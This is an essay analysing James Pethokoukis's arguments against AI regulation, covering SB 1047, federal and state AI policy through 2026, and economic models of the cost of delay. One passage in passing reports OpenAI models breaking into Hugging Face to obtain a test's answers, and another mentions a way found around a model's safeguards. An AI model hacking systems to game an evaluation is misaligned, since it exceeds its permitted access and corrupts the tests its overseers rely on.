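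The comparison with cars is weaker than it sounds, because carmakers do pay for accidents caused by defective designs. SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, which is also the standard in negligence law. Pethokoukis argues that existing liability law can deal with AI, so he should find that part of the bill fairly easy to accept. Bailey could answer that nobody yet knows what reasonable care means for a model that thousands of strangers may alter.

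Newsom objected for other reasons. He complained that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions, even if no one used the system in a risky setting. He also warned, as quoted in GZERO Media's *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes California's AI safety bill*, that a law aimed only at the biggest models could create "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. Pethokoukis had raised the same fear about an American AI Act four months earlier. But Newsom was not against regulating AI, and Fortune (2024) reported that he had signed 17 other AI bills in the preceding weeks.

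Supporters replied that the bill left start-ups alone and mostly required the richest developers to write a safety plan and follow it. Many of those developers had already promised something similar. This is a good answer to the complaint about small companies, but the bill also banned releasing unreasonably dangerous models, which went further than a duty to plan. The reply also doesn't address Newsom's point about small models, though a law that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers.

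Taken together, these objections leave legislators few options. Howell faulted the EU for regulating particular uses of AI, while Bailey sided with critics who faulted California for regulating the technology instead of its uses. The two don't have to agree with each other, but a writer in Lawfare who is sceptical of AI regulation in general complained of a similar pattern among individual critics, who accept that AI could soon cause a catastrophe and that narrow rules to prevent one are necessary, but oppose each actual bill. One of the essay's examples is Dean Ball, who has been a guest on Pethokoukis's podcast.

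### Biden's order and the Senate

On 30 October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI, and Pethokoukis attacked it the same day in the New York Post. In *Biden threatens to stifle US tech innovation with a too hasty AI power grab* (Pethokoukis, 2023), he called the idea that AI might kill everyone "science fiction" and said the real danger was hasty regulation. He objected to the order's use of the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets presidents direct private industry, to make companies give the federal government their safety test results. He would have preferred government research, perhaps a federally funded "moonshot on AI safety".

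The order's requirement to share test results was closer to a reporting rule than to the requirement for prior permission that Pethokoukis rejected in 2026. In 2023 he objected to the order partly because of what it might lead to, citing Thierer's warning that federal agencies could gradually turn voluntary guidelines into firm rules.

On the podcast, Thierer said he likes the voluntary AI guidance from the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but he counted at least five bills in Congress that would give it "some enforcement teeth". He thought the Biden administration was already regulating by threat in the name of algorithmic fairness, without waiting for Congress.

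He was much happier with the Senate. In May 2023, senators had praised the OpenAI chief executive, Sam Altman, and the AI critic Gary Marcus for proposing licences and new regulatory bodies. A year later, a bipartisan working group led by the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, left those ideas out of its report. The group recommended about $30 billion in spending, which Thierer called "high-tech pork", and sent the details back to the committees.

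Pethokoukis thought it "a big positive" that technology kept advancing while Congress was too dysfunctional to legislate, because the benefits would become more obvious in the meantime. But new dangers might also become more obvious, as they did with Mythos, and a dysfunctional Congress will be no better at dealing with those.

### Who should make the rules?

Gridlock in Washington doesn't stop states from regulating AI. Thierer counted 738 AI bills in May 2024, of which about 111 were federal and most of the rest were from the states. He wanted Congress to impose a "learning period" during which states could not regulate AI, and he cited the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which temporarily stopped states from taxing internet access. He doubted that Congress would agree, because none of the federal bills mentioned state law.

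Congress took up the idea within a year. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a large budget bill. Thierer supported it in *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, warning of the "Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks". States could still have passed laws that treated AI like any other technology. But LawAI, a legal research group, called the proposal unprecedented in substance and scope because it would have blocked state laws without any federal AI policy to replace them. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

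President Trump then tried preemption by executive order on 11 December 2025. The law firm Goodwin (2025) questioned whether the administration could do alone what Congress had refused to do. A bipartisan House draft in June 2026, described in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would override state laws for only three years. The dispute continued at the end of November. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reported that EPIC had contested every federal attempt at preemption since the previous December.

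States learned from the failure of SB 1047. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that later bills on frontier models focused more on transparency and less on liability. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish their plans for avoiding catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) says New York's RAISE Act takes the same "trust but verify" approach and fits with California's rules. Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

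So far, frontier developers don't face much of a patchwork. Thierer's warning is more convincing for AI in hiring, insurance and other ordinary uses, where the state bills differ more. Will Rinehart of AEI has a different worry. He told Reason that any comprehensive AI law in California would probably become the national standard, because so many AI companies are there and the market is so large. Companies would then have one set of rules, but most Americans would have had no vote on them.

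Pethokoukis himself has said little about any of this. He asked Thierer whether Congress should preempt state AI regulation, but didn't give his own answer. In July 2025, three weeks after the Senate vote and before SB 53 became law, Pethokoukis (2025) mentioned in passing in *Trump's New AI Plan Is Necessary but Insufficient* that American states were pursuing "their own regulatory hobbyhorses". If he favours publishing safety practices with independent checks, as a digest of his newsletter reports, the new state laws are fairly close to what he wants, although he might still prefer Congress to have written them.

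### The federal controls of 2026

In the same essay, Pethokoukis was more worried about advanced AI than he had been in 2023. He praised Trump's AI Action Plan for rejecting comprehensive regulation and for being "Proactionary rather than precautionary", meaning that it deals with harms as they appear. But he criticised it for not addressing superintelligence, and he worried that machines might one day outthink their makers and act against their wishes. He put the chance of this at "Likely not zero" and pointed to researchers who want closer oversight of data centres and rigorous testing of whether AI systems do what people intend. He didn't say which of those measures he would support.

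Pethokoukis had never been sure what Trump would do. On the podcast in 2024, Thierer praised a memo from the end of Trump's first term that told agencies to weigh costs and benefits before regulating AI, but he thought Republicans would have to choose between attacking big technology companies and competing with China. Pethokoukis said he wasn't sure where all the Republicans stood. Trump revoked Biden's order on the first day of his second term, according to Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable*. By May 2026, Pethokoukis was saying that the administration had come to Washington to clear the way for AI but was now considering formal oversight.

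Lyons argued against that oversight on the same day as Pethokoukis. He doubted that officials could certify a model as safe when its own developers can't eliminate its mistakes, and he thought the cost of approval would be harder for start-ups to bear than for OpenAI or Anthropic. He pointed out that Anthropic had held Mythos back without a government mandate and given selected companies access so they could strengthen their defences.

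Trump's order of 2 June seemed to give the critics what they wanted. It set up a voluntary programme for testing frontier models before release, and NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) noted that one clause rules out using it to create mandatory licensing. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department restricted access to Mythos and to Fable 5, the version Anthropic had released to the public. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), Amazon had told officials about a way around Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic had 90 minutes to take both models down.

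The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to work with the government on standards for future releases. In *The Mythos Moment and the Reordering of AI Governance*, Rinehart (2026) called the result "an ad hoc licensing regime" in which companies may release a model only if they meet standards that officials devise in secret.

This is bad news for opponents of licensing, and it also weakens two of their arguments. If Amazon's warning was accurate, Anthropic's self-policing had missed something important within weeks of Lyons's praise for it. And the government used existing export controls to stop the release, so it didn't need a new AI law. When Pethokoukis told Howell that America already had plenty of laws, he was thinking of courts and product recalls, but existing laws also let officials withdraw a model in an afternoon, with no published standard for a developer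 to meet.

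## What does caution cost, and when is it worth the price?

Pethokoukis's complaints about particular laws rest on an argument about delay. The argument is that AI will make the economy grow faster and rules will postpone that growth. The economy never makes up the loss, because later growth builds on a smaller base. A rule is therefore worth having only if it prevents enough harm to outweigh the loss from delay. He doesn't appear to have set out the argument in these steps or estimated the amounts involved, but its strength depends on how large they are.

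### A worked example

Suppose, in an example that is not Pethokoukis's, that the economy would grow by 2 percent a year without AI and 3 percent with it. If a rule postpones AI, growth stays at 2 percent during the delay and rises to 3 percent afterwards. Each year of delay multiplies later output by 1.02/1.03, so a six-month delay leaves output about 0.5 percent lower than it would have been without the rule, and a five-year delay leaves it about 4.8 percent lower.

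The gap compounds only while the delay lasts. After that it stays the same as a share of the economy, although it keeps growing in dollars. In his 2023 essay on explosive growth, Pethokoukis distinguished a growth effect, which changes the long-run growth rate, from a level effect, which happens once. A pause causes a one-time loss, but a rule that made research permanently less productive would eventually do more damage. If it permanently cut growth from 3 percent to 2.9 percent, the loss after fifty years would be about as large as the loss from a five-year delay, and it would still be widening. The arithmetic supports his fear of permanent precaution more than his opposition to a six-month pause.

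Suppose that a catastrophe would end all output, and that society values the future in proportion to output. To break even, a delay would then have to cut the risk of catastrophe by about one percentage point for every 1 percent it reduces output. That works out to about half a point for a six-month delay, say from 10 percent to 9.5 percent, and nearly five points for a five-year delay.

These results depend heavily on how much AI adds to growth. In *Regulating AI: Six Principles and Their Consequences*, the Harvard economist Jason Furman cites estimates of 0.1 to 1 percentage point a year, so the example uses the top of that range. The table adds two much more extreme possibilities, including the 30 percent growth that Erdil and Besiroglu discussed.

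| Yearly growth with AI | Output lost after a six-month delay | Output lost after a five-year delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 0.05% | 0.5% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 4.8% |
| 10% | 3.7% | 31% |
| 30% | 11% | 70% |

Delaying AI means giving up more benefits if AI is more powerful, but more powerful AI is also likely to be more dangerous. It is therefore hard to justify forecasting very large benefits but very low risks.

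The example understates the harm of delay because it ignores the lives that earlier medicine would save. It also understates the case for delay, because most people would not stake everything they have on a modest gain. Finally, it assumes that waiting reduces the risk. A six-month delay would achieve little if nobody used it for safety work, and it might even increase the danger if a less careful developer caught up.

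### How much risk is growth worth?

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagined an AI that raises growth to 10 percent a year but carries a 1 percent risk of human extinction for each year of use. Standard American figures imply that a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. This ratio rises as people get richer and have more to lose. In the model, society should stop using the AI when the ratio reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk.

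How long society should use the AI depends on risk aversion, meaning how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If the coefficient of risk aversion is 1, society should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when it is 57 percent richer and has run a 4 percent risk of extinction. But if the yearly risk is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, society shouldn't use the AI at all, even with the lower coefficient. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the useful finding is how much a small change in them affects the result.

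In a second model, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts AI. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that would be worth accepting.

| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

For a fairly risk-averse society, even infinite consumption justifies only a little more risk than 10 percent growth does, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. People would accept a much larger risk to halve the death rate, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to 200 years.

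Jones's figures also change the worked example, which in effect valued a year of life at one year's consumption. If a year of life is worth six times that, a five-year delay breaks even when it cuts the risk of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points, not 4.8. But if AI would also have halved the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, about 2.5 percent of the population would die because of the delay. In Jones's model, that is as bad as a 2.5-point risk of extinction. These deaths would account for about three quarters of the harm from the delay.

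The best argument against delay is about health, although Pethokoukis usually argues from growth. Furman counts cancer deaths from slower drug discovery and crashes from slower progress on self-driving cars among the risks of slow AI development. But halving the death rate is an assumption rather than a forecast. Jones acknowledges that many people think a 10 percent chance of extinction is worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population, and those people would accept less risk.

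The second model compares adopting AI with never adopting it, so it applies more directly to a ban than to a pause. Jones notes that waiting may be best if the risk can be lowered in the meantime. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, "The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk", extends the analysis to pauses. In August 2025 its author corrected an error in the code and found that some pause was optimal in certain cases.

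### Paying for safety instead of waiting

In *The economics of AI apocalypse*, Pethokoukis (2025) discussed a paper by Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, who calculated that a society with realistic risk aversion should accept less than a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction from advanced AI. He took the paper as a reminder that some people who talk calmly about pauses and guardrails actually want to end AI development. He objected that its conclusions depend on assumptions nobody can prove, and he thought it too dismissive of existing dangers, such as pandemics and nuclear war, that AI might help reduce.

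Both objections are reasonable. The gap between one in 100,000 and Jones's 35 percent shows how much the assumptions matter. But uncertainty about the size of a risk is not a reason to treat it as small, and Pethokoukis is more relaxed about the assumptions behind forecasts of AI-driven growth, which nobody can prove either.

Pethokoukis's "deeper critique" came from the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who argues that AI has no goals and is no more likely to come alive than a toaster. But software can do damage in pursuit of an objective without being alive, as OpenAI models did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to get the answers to a test.

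The same issue of the newsletter covered a second paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The paper starts from Covid-19, when the United States gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. American agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

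The main calculation assumes that the risk of extinction over ten years is 1 percent and that spending could halve it. The best level of spending is then 15.8 percent of GDP a year, even if society gives no weight to future generations. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best level averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it. The weakest input is the effectiveness of the spending, since nobody knows how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

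Pethokoukis concluded that such work is useful in practice as support for "some" increase in safety research, perhaps through the federal moonshot he has long been open to. This fits his general argument because research doesn't have to delay anything. However, even 1 percent of American GDP is around $300 billion a year, whereas Growiec and Prettner put spending on AI safety in 2020 at $50 million. Research also protects people only if the labs use it, and a lab in a race may not use it voluntarily.

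### Learning by using AI

Howell gave Pethokoukis another reason not to wait when she asked how anyone could learn AI's risks without releasing it and watching how it develops. The economist Joshua Gans modeled a similar idea in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). In his model, a regulator doesn't know whether AI is harmful. The more people use it in the first of two periods, the more likely any harm is to be discovered before the second.

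In a made-up example, AI brings a benefit of 1 in each period and, if it is harmful, damage of 2. A regulator who thinks harm is 60 percent likely expects a net loss of 0.2 in the first period, and should refuse if there is no chance to learn. But full adoption reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the regulator withdraws it. If it is safe, which has a 40 percent chance, society gains 1 in the second period. That is worth 0.4 on average, more than the expected loss, so even this pessimistic regulator should allow it.

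The result depends on being able to withdraw AI. If adoption is irreversible, an optimistic regulator should slow it, although a pessimistic one may still want a limited trial. If laboratory tests can reveal the harm, as Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman assumed in earlier work, the need to learn is no reason to hurry adoption.

A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model that its developer has published for anyone to download. Gans's argument for speed is therefore weakest for the open-source models that Howell and Pethokoukis were keen to protect. The argument also mostly concerns harms that society can survive and learn from, such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks.

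Gans presented the model partly as a response to the pause letter, but people would have kept using existing systems during that pause, so much of this learning could have continued.

### Nuclear power, housing and GDPR

Pethokoukis offered some historical evidence that caution can do harm in his conversation with Howell. He said that an American nuclear reactor had just gone online with no others ready to follow, that housing laws make productive cities very expensive, and that venture capital for smaller technology firms had suffered under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. He gave no figures, and about the reactor he said only that one could argue regulation played a role.

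These cases, like the vaccine and atomic bomb examples in his reply to the pause letter, were chosen to fit the argument, and they leave out rules that worked, such as those on aircraft safety. Nuclear power also failed for reasons other than regulation. Gans cites research by Kevin Bryan on how early reactor designs followed military needs rather than safety and efficiency, and how the industry then found it hard to change them.

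Housing is even less comparable to AI models, since builders and officials already know what a block of flats does. Both cases are more relevant to the buildings and electricity that AI needs. Furman says the most obvious way existing rules hold AI back is through permits for data centres and power sources. A country could make those permits much easier to get and still regulate frontier models strictly.

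The evidence on GDPR is much better. *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compares venture deals in the EU and the United States before and after the law became enforceable in May 2018. Deals in the two places had followed similar trends until about then, so the researchers treated the later divergence as the effect of GDPR. They estimated that the law cut the number of EU deals per week by 17.6 percent and the average deal size by 39.6 percent.

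That version had only about four months of data from after the law took effect. A later one used data from January 2014 to April 2019 and found 26.1 percent fewer monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The effect was larger in the first six months, though some of it lasted. A follow-up by Jia, Jin and colleagues, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (2025), found that American investors led 20.63 percent fewer deals in the EU. The estimated fall for EU investors, about 13 percent, was not statistically significant.

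These costs are serious, and Pethokoukis was right to mention them, but the true loss might be smaller. As Jia and colleagues pointed out, some of the missing European money may have gone to American firms, in which case comparing Europe with the United States would exaggerate the damage. The studies also don't measure what Europeans gained in privacy, or how many of the lost firms depended on uses of data that the law was meant to stop.

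GDPR applies to small firms as well as large ones, so it is a reasonable guide to how broad rules on ordinary uses of AI might affect start-ups. It is a much weaker guide to the effects of laws that cover only a handful of very rich frontier developers. Furman cites the GDPR research as evidence that Europe's AI rules have slowed its progress, but that research is about a privacy law and predates the EU AI Act by years.

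Investors disliked GDPR partly because nobody was sure what compliance required, and vague AI rules could well put them off for the same reason.

### Do 123 incidents show that AI is safe?

Howell also argued that AI had done little harm so far. She told Pethokoukis that Stanford researchers had counted 123 cases of AI causing harm in 2023, a tiny number compared with how often people use it. He agreed that it "doesn't seem like a massive number".

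The figure comes from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024), which took it from the public AI Incident Database. It was 32.3 percent higher than the year before. But the database includes only incidents that somebody notices and reports, and one entry may involve many victims or separate acts. The report's own example is the spread of sexually explicit deepfakes of Taylor Swift. Dividing the number of entries by the number of times people use AI therefore doesn't give a rate of harm.

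Even the count for 2023 has changed. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2025) reports 233 incidents in 2024, 56.4 percent more than in 2023, which implies about 149 incidents in 2023 rather than the 123 reported a year earlier. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) explains that the database keeps adding cases for past years.

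Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) puts the total for 2025 at 362. AI News reported that the OECD's broader automated monitor recorded 435 incidents in January 2026 alone. These increases make the 2023 figure a poor basis for reassurance. They don't prove that AI is becoming more dangerous per use, because people also use it more and journalists pay more attention to it.

Counting small harms is also a poor way to estimate the risk of rare disasters. Howell said that people had been using these systems for seven or eight years, and suggested that any disasters should have appeared by now. But if the chance of a disaster were 10 percent a year, there would be a 43 percent chance of seeing none in eight years. Today's models can also do things that 2018's models couldn't, so the early years are weak evidence about the present.

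### Would early rules prevent a backlash?

The most interesting objection in the episode, which Pethokoukis passed on from other people, is that modest guardrails now could prevent both a disaster and the very severe rules the public would demand after it. This makes the cost of delay an argument for regulation. In the worked example, a six-month delay costs about 0.5 percent of later output, while a five-year freeze after a disaster costs about 4.8 percent. Early rules that cause the shorter delay would be justified on growth alone if they made the freeze about ten percentage points less likely, but nobody knows whether they would.

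His own example of nuclear power gives the objection some support. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American regulators tightened their rules and didn't license construction of a new reactor until 2012. But reactor orders had collapsed before the accident, so the tighter rules explain only part of the decline in construction.

Pethokoukis saw that the objection's main weakness is its assumption that regulators know what to regulate against. Howell agreed and said they often don't. When complicated systems interact, people may be unable to foresee a failure however hard they try. She thought the EU was guarding against problems it had already met in older technology, such as bias and deepfakes. She advised waiting for more information and having tools ready in case of disaster.

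That is a good reply to rules that ban particular uses or features of AI based on a guess. It is less convincing against requirements to report accidents, let outsiders test models or keep the ability to shut them down, because these can help even when nobody has predicted the specific harm. Howell also wants tools of this kind ready, and governments and labs would have to set them up before the disaster.
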